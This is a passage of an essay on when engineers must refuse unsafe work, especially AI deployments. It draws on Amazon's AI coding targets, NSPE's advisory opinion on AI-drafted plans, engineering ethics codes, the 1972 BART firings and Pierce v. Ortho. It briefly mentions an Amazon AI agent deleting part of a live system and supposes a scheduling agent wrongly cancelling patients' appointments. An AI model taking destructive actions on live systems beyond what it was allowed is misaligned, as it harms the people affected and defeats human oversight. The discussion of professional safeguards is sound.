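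It did give engineers one useful protection. If current AI tools don't help with someone's work, Terkowitz wrote, that is "a finding, not a failing", and the engineer should document the reasons and take them to their manager. An engineer could presumably use the same route to warn that a tool is dangerous, but the manager still decides.

### The employees' letter

In late November 2025, before the December interruption, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter asking the chief executive, Andy Jassy, and other senior leaders for a bigger say. They signed anonymously, but the group behind the letter, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, published their job titles. The signatories ranged from Whole Foods cashiers to high-ranking engineers, and more than 2,400 people at other organisations, including Google and Apple, added their support, according to LeadDev (2025). Amazon employs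 about 1.53 million people, so fewer than one in a thousand signed.

The Amazon employees who signed the open letter were mainly concerned about climate, jobs and surveillance. Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*, reports that they accused the company of "casting aside its climate goals to build AI" and of forcing them to use the technology while working to cut their jobs. They also said that managers expected more output in less time and required them to build "wasteful" AI tools for projects that didn't need them.

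Amazon Employees for Climate Justice demanded that Amazon power all its data centres with renewable energy and keep its AI out of violence, surveillance and mass deportation. Its third demand, the most relevant to unsafe deployment, was for working groups of non-managers with "significant ownership" over each organisation's goals and over "how or if AI should be used" there. Such a group could have questioned the 80% target or asked for a second approval before an agent changed a live system, whereas a reviewer can only judge the changes that reach her.

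Amazon called the climate accusation "categorically false" and pointed to its investments in nuclear and renewable energy. On the job cuts, a spokesperson referred Fortune to an earlier memo from Beth Galetti, the executive in charge of personnel. Amazon's reply, as Paoli reported it, did not address the working groups. Nearly a year later, Amazon's Senior Principal and Distinguished Engineers, who are among its most senior technical staff, debated the new guidelines on AI.

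Many engineers wanted to use Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which Amazon was restricting in favour of Kiro. Some complained that customers would ask why Amazon sold a tool its own staff could not use. About six months after the Kiro memo, the company gave way on this narrower request and made both tools available, according to Tangermann in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*. Amazon kept the weekly target of 80%.

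## What engineering codes of ethics require when AI does the work

An Amazon reviewer who blocks a bad change is using a power that Amazon gave her and can take back. Many engineers also have duties that come from professional societies' codes of ethics, not from their employers. One such society, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), represents licensed engineers in the United States. Its Board of Ethical Review publishes advisory opinions on how the code applies to particular cases. Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns an engineer who had handed much of a job to AI.

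### The ruling on Engineer A

Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer, had to deliver a report on a newly recognised contaminant and design plans for changing the groundwater infrastructure at a client's site. The mentor who used to check Engineer A's drafts had recently retired. Engineer A entered the client's information into an open-source AI program to draft the report, and made the plans with an AI drafting tool that was new to the market. Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gave the plans only a cursory review.

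The client was mostly happy with the report, though it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The board approved of part of the work on the report because Engineer A was competent to judge the text and had verified it, which kept it under Engineer A's "direction and control", as the code requires. But the board considered uploading the client's data to the open-source program equivalent to putting it in the public domain, and Engineer A had not asked permission. The report also lacked proper technical citations.

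The board had more serious concerns about the plans. It held that using the tool was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A had failed to keep "responsible charge" of the work. NSPE defines responsible charge as active engagement in the engineering from conception to completion, so only reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them is not enough. The board compared AI to an intern, whose supervisor should set the constraints, challenge the recommendations, and accept a result only after understanding it.

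The board contradicted itself on disclosure. It wrote in its discussion that the AI's contribution warranted disclosure under the rule on crediting other people's work, but in its conclusion it found no duty to tell the client unless the contract required it, and only encouraged engineers to consider doing so.

Nobody had pressed Engineer A to use AI, so the board never considered a mandate, but its reasoning does not depend on who chose the tool. It held that AI-generated work needs at least as much scrutiny as a person's, and that a licensed engineer takes responsibility for a design by stamping it with a seal. An employer can order an engineer to use a drafting tool, but if a quota leaves her no time to check the output, she cannot properly seal it.

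Responsible charge is also a stricter test than the code review most software companies rely on. Under Amazon's reported sign-off rule, senior engineers would have seen AI-assisted changes only after somebody had finished them, so they would not have been in responsible charge by NSPE's definition. A junior engineer who directed the AI from the start might have met that definition.

In 1990, the National Society of Professional Engineers' Board of Ethical Review allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-aided drafting. In 1998, it considered a CD-ROM whose seller promised that someone who had never designed a highway could do so by clicking on a window. The board held that an engineer with no experience of such work could not ethically offer design services by relying on the disc. The American Society of Civil Engineers similarly stated in a July 2024 policy that AI "cannot be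 held accountable" and cannot replace a professional engineer's judgment, as its general counsel, Tara Hoke, reported in a 2025 article.

### The clauses that bear on refusal

Engineer A was careless with a tool. An engineer who has an unsafe order needs other parts of the code, which NSPE last revised in July 2019. Its first canon is to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", and three of its rules cover the moment of conflict:

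- Rule II.1.a applies when somebody overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property. The engineer must notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate".
- Rule II.2.b bars engineers from signing documents on subjects in which they lack competence, or documents prepared outside their direction and control.
- Rule III.2.b bars them from completing, signing or sealing plans that do not conform to applicable engineering standards. If the employer insists, they must notify the proper authorities and "withdraw from further service on the project".

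Only III.2.b requires an engineer to withdraw, and it applies to breaches of standards rather than to danger. A bridge engineer whose boss wants thinner steel than the design standard allows knows that the rule applies. The hospital engineer has no comparable standard for how often a scheduling agent may cancel the wrong appointment. Rule II.1.a covers her case because it concerns danger, but it requires her to give notice and does not mention refusing.

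In several opinions the board has gone further and told engineers not to do the work. O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, lists some of them. One engineer could not remove emergency exit lights from a building's specifications to save money, even on a supervisor's order. A computer engineer could not write a program that would understate the pollution from power generators. In the pollution case the board put public health above loyalty to the employer. It also noted that the program might break pollution laws, which makes the precedent a little weaker for the hospital engineer, whose order is probably lawful.

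Three more codes apply to people who build software. IEEE, the international society for electrical engineers and related professions, and the Association for Computing Machinery, or ACM (2018), each have one. In 1999, a joint task force of the two societies wrote the third, the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, specifically for software engineers.

| Code | What to do about a danger | Whether to take part |
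|---|---|---|
| NSPE | Notify the employer or client, and other appropriate authorities, if overruled | Do not seal work from outside one's control; withdraw if the employer insists on substandard plans |
| Joint software engineering code | Disclose it to appropriate persons or authorities | Approve software only with "a well-founded belief that it is safe" |
| ACM | Report it; if leaders do not act, whistleblowing "may be necessary" | One's own ethical judgment is "the final guide" |
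| IEEE | Disclose it promptly | No clause |

The joint code fits the hospital best. Software carries no seal, but somebody usually has to approve a release, and under this code an engineer must withhold approval unless she has good grounds for thinking the software safe, even if she cannot prove it is dangerous. Engineers must also review each other's work candidly and document the review properly. The silent approvals that He and colleagues counted hardly meet that requirement. Managers must not ask an engineer to do anything inconsistent with the code, or punish anyone for raising ethical concerns about a project. However, the duties apply "as appropriate", which leaves plenty of room for argument.

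ACM's code covers AI in the most detail. Under it, computing professionals should take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce the risks of machine-learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, it needs frequent reassessment "or it should not be deployed". The code is less helpful to an engineer who wants to halt an agent that is already running. It allows unauthorised access to disrupt malicious systems in exceptional circumstances, but a scheduling agent that makes mistakes is not malicious. The engineer would have to rely on a broader exception, which allows access if she has a compelling reason to think it serves the public good.

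IEEE's code is the shortest of the four. Members agree to disclose dangers and not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation. IEEE has also defended the duty to the public in a court brief for engineers whom the BART rail system fired in 1972.

### The argument for a duty to refuse

The codes contain rules but little argument. The argument for a duty to refuse an unsafe deployment usually has four premises:

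1. The work endangers the public.
2. The engineer is competent to judge that it does.
3. She has objected inside the organisation, and the objection has failed.
4. Refusing will help.

If all four are true, an engineer who goes ahead knowingly contributes to a harm she could have reduced, and her employer's instruction is a poor excuse. Each is harder to establish at the hospital than it looks.

*The work endangers the public.* The hospital engineer fears cancellations that nobody notices, but clerks make mistakes too. Suppose clerks wrongly cancel 6 appointments in every 10,000, and a colleague or patient catches 5 of those in time. The agent wrongly cancels only 3, but nobody catches them, so three patients miss treatment instead of one. With a better way of catching errors, the agent would be safer than the clerks, and refusing to deploy it would harm patients. She needs to know how many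 errors go uncaught under each arrangement, and a month's trial on a copy of the system would give her at least a rough estimate.

*She is competent to judge.* She knows the software, the permissions and how agents fail. She probably knows less about what a week's delay does to a cancer patient, or whether the clinic phones everybody the day before. The joint code's sensible rule is to ask professionals who have the competence one lacks, and an oncology nurse could settle both questions quickly. ACM warns that misguided reports of risk can do harm. But the manager who gave the order may know less than she does about how the agent fails. And if nobody at the hospital can predict its errors, ACM's rule on unpredictable systems supports waiting, so the hospital can't use her uncertainty as an argument for going live.

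*Internal objection has failed.* One refusal from one manager is thin evidence of this. The patient-safety officer may not have heard about the plan, and a manager who rejected a general safety objection may still agree to have a clerk approve cancellations on a screen. But the engineer can't be expected to exhaust every channel when the agent goes live on Friday and an internal appeal takes months. Rule II.1.a applies as soon as somebody overrules her. Under the joint code, she should normally raise a serious violation with the people involved, and go to the authorities when raising it with them is clearly "impossible, counter-productive or dangerous". She can wait longer if the likely harm is a wrong booking, which the hospital can correct, than if patients could miss a month of treatment, which can't be reversed.

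The premise that refusing will help is the weakest. A colleague may set up the agent instead, perhaps less carefully. If she stayed on the project, she could add an alert for whenever the agent touches an oncology appointment, and that might protect more patients than refusing would. But a refusal with written reasons can also help, because it forces the manager to find somebody else to take responsibility and leaves a record that makes the next person more cautious. If she is the only person who can grant the agent access to live records, refusing stops the deployment, at least for a while.

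Many people think it is wrong to do certain things even if somebody else will do them anyway, and the codes seem to share this view. III.2.b requires an engineer to withdraw from substandard plans even if a replacement is waiting, and the joint code forbids her to approve unsafe software even if the next reviewer will.

### Whether the codes demand refusal

All four codes require an engineer to tell someone about a danger. NSPE's code and the joint code also require her to withhold her signature or approval from work that fails those codes' tests. The ACM code leaves the decision to take part to her judgment, so she may refuse. None of the codes imposes a general duty to refuse or requires her to prevent the deployment.

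The clauses make more sense as requirements about specific acts than as a duty to refuse whenever the public is in danger. The word "paramount" could be read as imposing that broader duty, and the opinions about exit lights and pollution seem to support it, but taken literally it would forbid designing cars, which kill people every day. At the hospital, the engineer would warn her manager and the patient-safety officer in writing, and would decline to approve the release or to give the agent unsupervised access to live records. She could still build the approval screen or run the trial, so she would be refusing only one instruction. Courts have disagreed on whether a code can support a lawsuit if the hospital dismisses her.

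### Who has to follow the codes

A society can act only against its own members. ACM can take what it calls remedial action against a member who breaches its code, but a developer who loses her membership can still keep her job. A state licensing board has more power over licensed engineers because it can take away their right to practise. These codes give neither body power over the hospital. NSPE notes that its code deals with services performed by "real persons", who in turn set policy inside companies.

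Most American engineers have no licence. PDH-Pro's *How Many Engineers are Licensed in the United States*, which relays figures from the national council of licensing boards, gives 494,542 licensed engineers in 2022. The larger figure of 931,640 counts licences, and many engineers hold one in several states. *Architecture and Engineering Occupations*, an unofficial list of job counts, shows roughly 1.65 million engineering jobs in 2024. On those numbers, at most about 30% of engineers have a licence, and the true share is probably lower because some licence holders have retired or moved into other work.

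Software developers are almost entirely outside the licensing system. The council, known as NCEES, runs the exam that engineers must pass to get a licence. NCEES's *Squared* (2026) reports that 29,838 people took it in the year to September 2025. Only 26 took the computer engineering version, of whom about 14 passed, and there was no software engineering version. A few developers may be licensed in another branch of engineering, but no state requires a licence to write a hospital's scheduling software.

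State laws also exempt many engineers in other fields from licensing. NSPE, which wants legislatures to abolish these exemptions, says they exist "to varying degrees" in 53 US states and territories. Its *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) argues that everyone in responsible charge of engineering that could affect public safety should have a licence. NSPE also says that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. NSPE represents licence holders and would gain from such a rule. The rule would also be hard to administer, since an exam on AI agents could be out of date by the time the boards approved it.

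Because the hospital engineer is unlicensed, no licensing board will punish her for obeying an unsafe order, but she also lacks a useful argument for refusing one. A licensed engineer can tell her manager that she would lose her licence if she sealed the plans, and that no other licensed engineer should seal them either, so the manager may be unable to get them sealed. An unlicensed developer can appeal only to a code that neither she nor her manager has to follow.

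### Attempts to fill the gap

The AI Craftspeople Guild, a group of software professionals who favour using AI, has tried to write down the missing duty to refuse. Its *ACG Manifesto* affirms "the right and duty of software professionals to refuse" to design, deploy or operate AI-assisted systems that are unsafe, deceptive or unverifiable, or that undermine human dignity, autonomy or trust. It calls refusal "a professional obligation, not a personal failing".

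The Guild's duty to refuse is more direct than anything in the older codes, and it covers operating a system as well as building one, so an engineer could invoke it after the agent goes live. But the Guild sets no conditions. An engineer doesn't have to be competent to judge the system, and she doesn't have to object to her manager first. "Unverifiable" could describe almost any product built on a large language model, since nobody can check every answer in advance, and a duty to refuse all of them would contradict the Guild's welcome for AI. The manifesto includes no procedure or sanction, and it binds no employer. Its members promise to support colleagues who refuse on principle, which may be its most useful part if they do so.

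For *What Should I Do?* (2026), Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues at Oregon State University, Microsoft and the software-analytics company DX asked 860 Microsoft developers in 2025 where they did and did not want AI in their work. They drew up 35 guidelines from the answers. A year later they asked 258 other developers, at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer, whether each guideline was clear, whether it applied to their work and whether they wanted to adopt it. On average, 89% of ratings favoured adoption.

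Several guidelines restrict what AI may do:

| Guideline | Share wanting to adopt it |
|---|---|
| AI must not change live systems, critical infrastructure, security settings or access controls on its own | 86% |
| AI must not make or finalise decisions critical to security or performance | 84% |
| AI must not make emergency-response decisions or contact stakeholders on its own | 84% |
| AI must not certify the quality of its own output | 83% |

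The rule on live systems nearly rules out the hospital's plan, and it would also have covered the Kiro deletion at Amazon. Some developers disagreed, including one who wanted agents to have their own identities and access to live systems, with a human still in control. The percentages leave out people who answered "unsure", and only 84 developers rated the infrastructure guidelines. About 8% of the Microsoft developers invited to take part responded. Of five other companies the researchers approached, only Pfizer agreed to participate.

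The guidelines are demands that developers make of AI, and none covers what a developer should do when her manager wants the opposite. Choudhuri and colleagues want teams to treat them as defaults they can revise. Still, they give the hospital engineer better evidence than her own opinion. She can show her manager that most developers who rated the rule, at companies that build and sell AI, want a person to approve changes to live systems. If enough employers adopted the rule, it might in time become the kind of "applicable engineering standard" that III.2.b depends on.

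### The antitrust limit on refusing together

One engineer's refusal is easy to work around, but an agreement across the profession to refuse can be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement among competing professionals not to supply a service may count as one.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) used to ban competitive bidding in its code of ethics, so engineers could not compete for a job on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to deceptively low bids, then inferior work, and finally danger to the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, decided on 25 April 1978. It held that restricting competition because competition might threaten safety was "a frontal assault on the basic policy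 of the Sherman Act". NSPE had to rescind the ban, but a note it still prints with its code explains that engineers and firms may *individually* refuse to bid.

The decision did not outlaw every professional rule about safety. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, and judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. O'Keefe argues that a professional rule against building unsafe AI could plausibly be judged under the rule of reason. A professional body would have to issue it, and it would have to correct a market failure without directly affecting prices or output. The most likely market failure is that engineers know far better than their customers whether a system is safe. As of 2021, O'Keefe knew of no antitrust challenge to any other engineering ethics rule, so the clauses already in the codes seem fairly secure.

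The argument has some weak points. Refusing to build something cuts its output to zero, although O'Keefe thinks the courts worry about output limits that raise the seller's profits. Courts also count only benefits to customers. The software's customer is the hospital, but the people at risk are its patients, so the most important reason for the rule might carry no weight in court. Even a rule that gets a full hearing may lose. In 1983 a federal appeals court declined to treat an American Medical Association rule that kept doctors from working with chiropractors as automatically illegal, but the association lost the case four years later.

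O'Keefe does not claim that a rule on unsafe AI would survive an antitrust challenge. The Guild's members are probably safe if each promises to use their own judgment, but agreeing not to work for a named company would be much riskier. Employees of one hospital who refuse together are in a better position, because US antitrust law largely exempts workers' collective action over their own terms of employment. The exemption is less certain to cover a refusal made purely for the patients' sake.

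## The BART engineers, fired in 1972 over automatic train control

In March 1972, the Bay Area Rapid Transit District (BART), the public body that built the new railway around San Francisco, dismissed three engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder, after they criticised the system meant to drive its trains. In January 1975, lawyers for IEEE, the electrical engineers' society, supported the three by asking a court to rule that an engineer's duty to the public is part of the employment contract. An employer who dismissed an engineer for protecting the public would then be breaking the contract, even if it had never adopted a code of ethics.

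### Trains that drove themselves

BART planned to run trains at up to 80 miles an hour with one attendant on board and machines doing most of the driving. *Automatic Train Control in Rail Rapid Transit* (1976), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, defines automatic train control as the techniques by which machines regulate trains for safety and efficiency. On BART, equipment along the track and on board set each train's speed, stopped it at stations and kept it a safe distance from the train ahead. The attendant watched the equipment and could override it to stop the train in an emergency, or drive by hand at 25 miles an hour.

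Westinghouse won the contract in 1967 with a bid of $26.1 million, $3 million below the next lowest. The law required BART to choose the lowest bidder, according to Roberts's *BART History*, a text dated 1976 that carries the name of BART's public information office. A consortium of three engineering firms, Parsons Brinckerhoff, Tudor and Bechtel, supervised the contractors for BART.

Stephen Unger, a computer scientist at Columbia University, gives a detailed account of the engineers' actions in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*. He worked from more than 40 documents and did not interview the three men. He led the campaign for IEEE to support them, so he was not a neutral observer.

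### From memos to dismissal

Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, worked for ten months with the Westinghouse group responsible for train control and came to doubt that the system would succeed. He complained mainly that BART had no systems engineering group, so nobody was responsible for checking that the control and propulsion equipment would work together. Starting in April 1969, he sent his superiors five memos about his concerns. In one report, he predicted that the system in full operation would average three and a half hours between failures, each of which would stop a train.

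Blankenzee, a programmer who joined him in 1971, also wrote memos. His managers gave him vague spoken answers and warned him not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, an electrical engineer in another section, monitored the contractors who installed and tested the equipment. He thought that BART and the consortium were supervising the contractors unprofessionally and that BART's announced opening dates were unrealistic. His managers did not act on his concerns either.

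Late in 1971, the three took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a BART director. Hjortsvang's memo to Helix is dated 18 November. Helix consulted two other directors and circulated a report to the whole board and top management, apparently without naming his sources. He also told the press. According to Friedlander's *The Case of the Three Engineers vs. BART*, Hjortsvang had thought that going public was the worst thing Helix could do to their proposals. Bruder had turned away a reporter some months earlier.

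The board held a public meeting on 24 or 25 February 1972; Unger's sources differ on the date. A consulting engineer, Edward Burfine, presented the criticisms, and the consortium and Westinghouse defended their work. The directors backed management by ten votes to two, which would account for all twelve members, or by eight to two according to one source.

BART's managers then worked out who had gone to Helix. The engineers falsely denied it. BART told them to resign or be dismissed, on 3 March by Unger's account or 2 March by Hjortsvang's. They refused, and BART dismissed them without written reasons. Hjortsvang said that the general manager, B. R. Stokes, accused them of disloyalty. BART ignored their requests for a hearing. Unger wrote to several BART managers for an explanation and got one reply, in which the writer declined to give any.

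### The Fremont accident and the state's inquiries

BART opened its first line on 11 September 1972, six months after the dismissals. On 2 October, a two-car train entered Fremont station too fast, ran through the sand barrier at the end of the platform and came to rest on a dirt slope. Roberts attributes the accident to the failure of a crystal in the train's control circuits, and *IEEE Spectrum*, the society's magazine, described a crystal oscillator that sent the wrong speed command. Unger, in a later encyclopedia entry, *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, attributes it to a short circuit in a transistor. Accounts of the injuries also differ. Unger reported several, while *BART History* mentions a few bruised passengers in its main text and no injuries in its chronology.

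The Fremont accident was good evidence that the system had serious faults, and Unger considered it decisive confirmation that the engineers were right. But Hjortsvang had predicted failures that would stop trains, and at Fremont the train failed to stop. Unger doesn't report that any of the three warned about the component that failed. Their broader complaint, that nobody was overseeing the system as a whole, was better supported. In August 1973 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, recommended abandoning the "fail-safe" concept, the idea of building equipment so that any fault leaves the train in a safe state. Its *Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development* (1973) called for an organised, disciplined approach to safety instead, which is close to what Hjortsvang had wanted.

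The state's inquiries began on 23 February, just before the board meeting, when Bruder, a licensed engineer, phoned William Jones, the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers, to ask for support. The society investigated and sent a report to the state senate in June. The legislature's investigation started from that report and found several instances of mismanagement. In January 1973, three distinguished engineers commissioned by the senate concluded that the engineering of the train control was substandard. The legislature's report did not mention the three fired engineers.

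In November 1972 some of the society's officers, including Jones, accused the local chapter that had investigated BART of breaking an ethics rule against criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter, but the society soon dropped the matter. Unger attributes this to pressure from members who worked for the consortium's firms.

In December 1973, BART told Westinghouse to install a second train detection system, called Sequential Occupancy Release. This kind of system treats a stretch of track as occupied until the train is detected further along, so it still accounts for a train that the main detectors miss. Engineers from BART, its consultants and the state regulator had agreed that a backup would be desirable once trains ran less than five minutes apart.

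BART also needed the state's approval to carry passengers through the tunnel under the bay. Until it got that approval in September 1974, the San Francisco line ran as a separate shuttle. The California Public Utilities Commission was still pursuing the system's faults in 1977, when its *Decision No. 87376* referred to a staff list of 67 safety-related items that needed correction.

### Were they right to go to the board?

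BART's managers had some grounds for complaint. Three employees had bypassed them anonymously, then lied when the managers tried to find out who was responsible. The board had also heard an engineer present the criticisms in public and had rejected them, and an organisation can't reopen a decision every time the losing side is sure it's right.

But Hjortsvang had been writing memos for more than two years without any significant response before he approached Helix. Helix was a director, so the engineers had reported to BART's own governing body, and Helix was the one who told the press. Under the engineering code, engineers must notify their employer when somebody overrules their safety judgment, but that rule hardly requires them to stop at the manager who overruled them. The approach to Helix therefore seems justified, but the false denial doesn't, although the warnings about troublemakers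 make it easy to understand.

In November 1974, BART itself sued the consortium, Westinghouse and two other suppliers for more than $200 million, alleging faulty design and manufacture.

An attendant could stop a single train, but the three engineers had no authority to delay the opening, and the line opened without them. The state could delay the tunnel service because BART needed its permission. Bruder's call to the society probably did more for passengers than the approach to Helix, since it led to the legislature's investigation, but that investigation reported only after the Fremont accident. A regulator with the power to refuse also needs to be able to judge what it is approving, and in 1973 the NTSB recommended that any state agency authorising rapid transit develop its own technical safety expertise.

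### The argument that the contract protects the engineer

The three men sued BART for $885,000, alleging breach of contract and violation of their constitutional rights. Blankenzee also alleged that BART officials had discouraged other employers from hiring him.

In March 1974, an IEEE committee on the social effects of technology voted unanimously to ask the society to intervene. IEEE's board responded by commissioning a friend-of-the-court brief, a legal argument submitted by someone who is not a party to the case. The brief set out general principles and left the facts of the dismissals to the parties. Its lawyers wanted two rulings, as IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute* records:

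- Evidence about professional ethics is relevant and the court should admit it.
- An engineer's contract includes an implied term that she will protect public safety, and an employer breaches that term by dismissing her for doing so.

Courts sometimes read an implied term into a contract because both sides must have taken it for granted. A delivery driver's contract doesn't need to say that he will stop at red lights, and a company that fired him for stopping at one would be punishing him for doing the job it hired him to do. IEEE's lawyers made a similar argument about engineers. If it had succeeded, the duty in the codes would have applied to employers as well, through a contract they had agreed to, and engineers could have relied on it without a licence or a special statute.

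A trial would have exposed weaknesses in the argument. BART could have replied that, under at-will employment, a term about how an engineer does her work doesn't limit when the employer may fire her. An unsafe train-control system is also harder to recognise than a red light, so a jury might have had to decide whether the engineers' fears were reasonable. And BART could have claimed that it fired the men for deceiving their managers, not for protecting the public. Since BART had given no written reasons, the engineers would have had to prove its motive by other means.

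Shortly after IEEE filed the brief, BART offered to settle, reportedly for $75,000. That was about 8% of the claim, or $25,000 for each of the three engineers if they shared it equally. They accepted because they were short of money and unsure of winning, and because their false denial weakened their case. The settlement ended the lawsuit before any court ruled on IEEE's argument, so the brief set no precedent. Unger later wrote that the brief was credited with prompting the offer. The timing fits, but BART may have had other reasons to avoid a trial.

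IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, a later retelling, recasts the brief as an argument about the public policy exception. That exception is related to the idea of an implied contract term, but only the implied term comes from the contract itself. Later courts had to decide how far either protects a professional.

The engineers needed one to two years to get their careers back on track. Looking back, they felt they could not have justified acting any other way.

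### Salvador Castro and the worth of a society's support

Late in 1995, Salvador Castro, a licensed engineer at the Pennsylvania medical-equipment company Air-Shields, examined an infant respirator at a colleague's request. He found a misplaced relief valve that in some circumstances could have exposed a baby's lungs to dangerously high pressure. Moving the valve would have fixed the problem, but hospitals already had several hundred of the machines. Castro told a manager. When he found some months later that nobody had acted, he said he would report the matter to the Food and Drug Administration. Unger's *Salvador Castro* reports that the company dismissed him in March 1996, saying he did not meet the requirements of his job.

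IEEE asked an experienced biomedical engineer to check Castro's claim, and he found it clearly valid. The society then promised to file a friend-of-the-court brief if the case went to trial. By April 2004, the case had been in the Pennsylvania courts for nearly eight years without reaching trial, according to *The Whistle-Blower's Dilemma* (Kumagai, 2004). The company had tried three times to have it thrown out. Castro had refused a settlement because he wanted to set a precedent for other engineers in Pennsylvania. He had worked only sporadically since losing his job. The FDA had forced a recall in December 1999, four years after he found the fault.

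IEEE's support was also unreliable over the decades. In August 1996 it opened an ethics hotline, which took one or two calls a week. A year later its executive committee closed the hotline for fear of lawsuits, although none had resulted. In 2005 IEEE barred its ethics committee from involvement in "employee-employer disputes", a restriction Elden (2015) complained about in *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice*. Elden, a former member of that committee's predecessor, noted that in the three main cases IEEE had supported, the employer had already fired the engineer. His volunteer group campaigned for a change, and in November 2017 the board voted to restore advice and support, according to ETHW's *IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV*.

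The National Society of Professional Engineers took a much less favourable view of a nearly identical case. In its Case 08-10, *Public Welfare*, an engineer at a fictional company called MedTech finds a misplaced relief valve on an infant respirator. When the valve has not been corrected after a month, he tells the manager that he will have to report it to a federal regulator unless the company acts promptly. The facts almost certainly come from Castro's case, since a disguised version of that case on the Online Ethics Center, a teaching site, also uses the name MedTech.

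The society's ethics board held that this warning was unethical because Castro was not an expert on respirators, a design team was apparently looking into the problem, and he had not tried other routes inside the company. The board's account is more favorable to the company than Unger's, in which Air-Shields seemed to be trying to cover up the fault. The BART engineers did better than Castro by the board's test, because they spent years writing internal memos before going to their own directors.

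## When courts and statutes protect a professional who refuses

BART's settlement left open whether an employer may dismiss an engineer for protecting the public. By then American courts had begun to limit at-will dismissal in simpler cases. In 1959 a California appeals court let an employee sue over his dismissal for refusing to lie to a legislative committee. In 1975 an Oregon court did the same for an employee dismissed for serving on a jury. Decisions like these created the public policy exception to at-will employment, and most states now recognise some form of it. Alabama's highest court rejected it in 1977, in the case of an employee who said a hospital had dismissed her for refusing to falsify medical records.

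Courts have more trouble when the order is lawful but, in the employee's professional judgement, dangerous. The Supreme Court of New Jersey considered such an order in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), an early and much-cited decision that also reviews the earlier cases.

### The doctor and the saccharin formula

Dr Grace Pierce ran the section of Ortho's research department that developed therapeutic drugs. In the spring of 1975 she was the only physician on a team working on liquid loperamide, a treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, and doctors disagreed at the time about whether saccharin was safe. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have taken about three months to develop. Then, apparently on a directive from the marketing division, everyone except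 Pierce decided to go ahead with the existing formula.

Going ahead meant asking the FDA for permission to test the drug on people. Pierce objected in a memo and told her supervisor that continuing would violate her Hippocratic oath. He took her off the project and asked her to choose others. Her pay would have stayed the same, but she believed the company was demoting her. She resigned in June and later sued. The trial judge had dismissed the case without a trial, so the Supreme Court resolved every factual doubt in her favor and assumed that Ortho had forced her out over the drug.

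The court used her case to establish the exception in New Jersey, where an employer may not dismiss an employee for declining an act that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy". The mandate can come from legislation, regulations or court decisions, and "in certain instances" from a professional code of ethics. A code that serves only the profession's own interests would probably not count, and neither would a regulation on purely technical matters. The court also allowed employees to sue for breach of contract, reasoning that every employment contract contains an unwritten promise not to dismiss someone for such a refusal. In the BART case, IEEE's lawyers had asked for recognition of a similar promise, but one that covered an engineer's duty to the public in general.

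Pierce still lost, by six votes to one. She had testified that she "didn't know" whether the formula was unsafe and that the question was controversial. Her lawyer told the court that he did not plan to offer expert evidence of danger at trial. No patient could receive the drug until Ortho had applied to the FDA and the agency had let the tests proceed, so the court concluded that Pierce could not have harmed anyone by continuing her work. It added that the case would be "far different" if the FDA had said no and Ortho had insisted on testing anyway. The court also found the oath's promise never to do harm too general to forbid research that involved no patients. The majority treated the dispute as a difference of medical opinion and held that Ortho was free to follow its own view.

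### Whether one conscience would run the project

The majority wrote that "chaos would result" if a single doctor's conscience could determine whether a project continued, because colleagues' consciences might lead them to disagree. An employee remains free to refuse work she finds unethical, but the employer may dismiss her for it unless a clear public policy supports her. The majority also reasoned that if the employee must point to a written expression of policy, employers can tell in advance which dismissals are risky, and judges can throw out weak claims before trial.

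Justice Morris Pashman, the lone dissenter, agreed with the new rule but thought his colleagues had misapplied it. Pierce had asked only to step aside and keep her job, not for the power to stop the drug, and Ortho had continued the project by reassigning staff. Pashman also doubted that the FDA made ethical employees unnecessary, since nobody knew whether the agency would learn that a safer formula was possible. He objected to any suggestion that Pierce had spoken too early, asking whether she was supposed to wait until the first infant was in front of her, ready for a dose with 44 times the saccharin concentration allowed in soda. The majority denied that it was requiring employees to wait until harm was imminent before refusing.

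Pashman named several written rules Pierce might have used, among them the Declaration of Helsinki on medical research, the American Medical Association's guidelines and the state's licensing law for doctors. He thought it unfair to deny her the chance to cite one, because she had prepared her case before the court announced that she needed such a rule.

Pashman seems to have been right about the "chaos" argument, because Ortho carried on without Pierce. His reply is weaker where the person refusing is hard to replace, as when the hospital engineer alone can give the agent access to live records, but a hospital can give somebody else that permission fairly quickly. The hospital would face a real cost if half a department refused and it had to keep paying people for work they wouldn't do.

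Pashman's complaint about fairness is also persuasive, though a better rule might not have won Pierce her case. She had told the court that experts disagreed, not that children would be hurt. An engineer who says only that AI agents are controversial will have the same problem.

### A pharmacist, an accountant and an inspector

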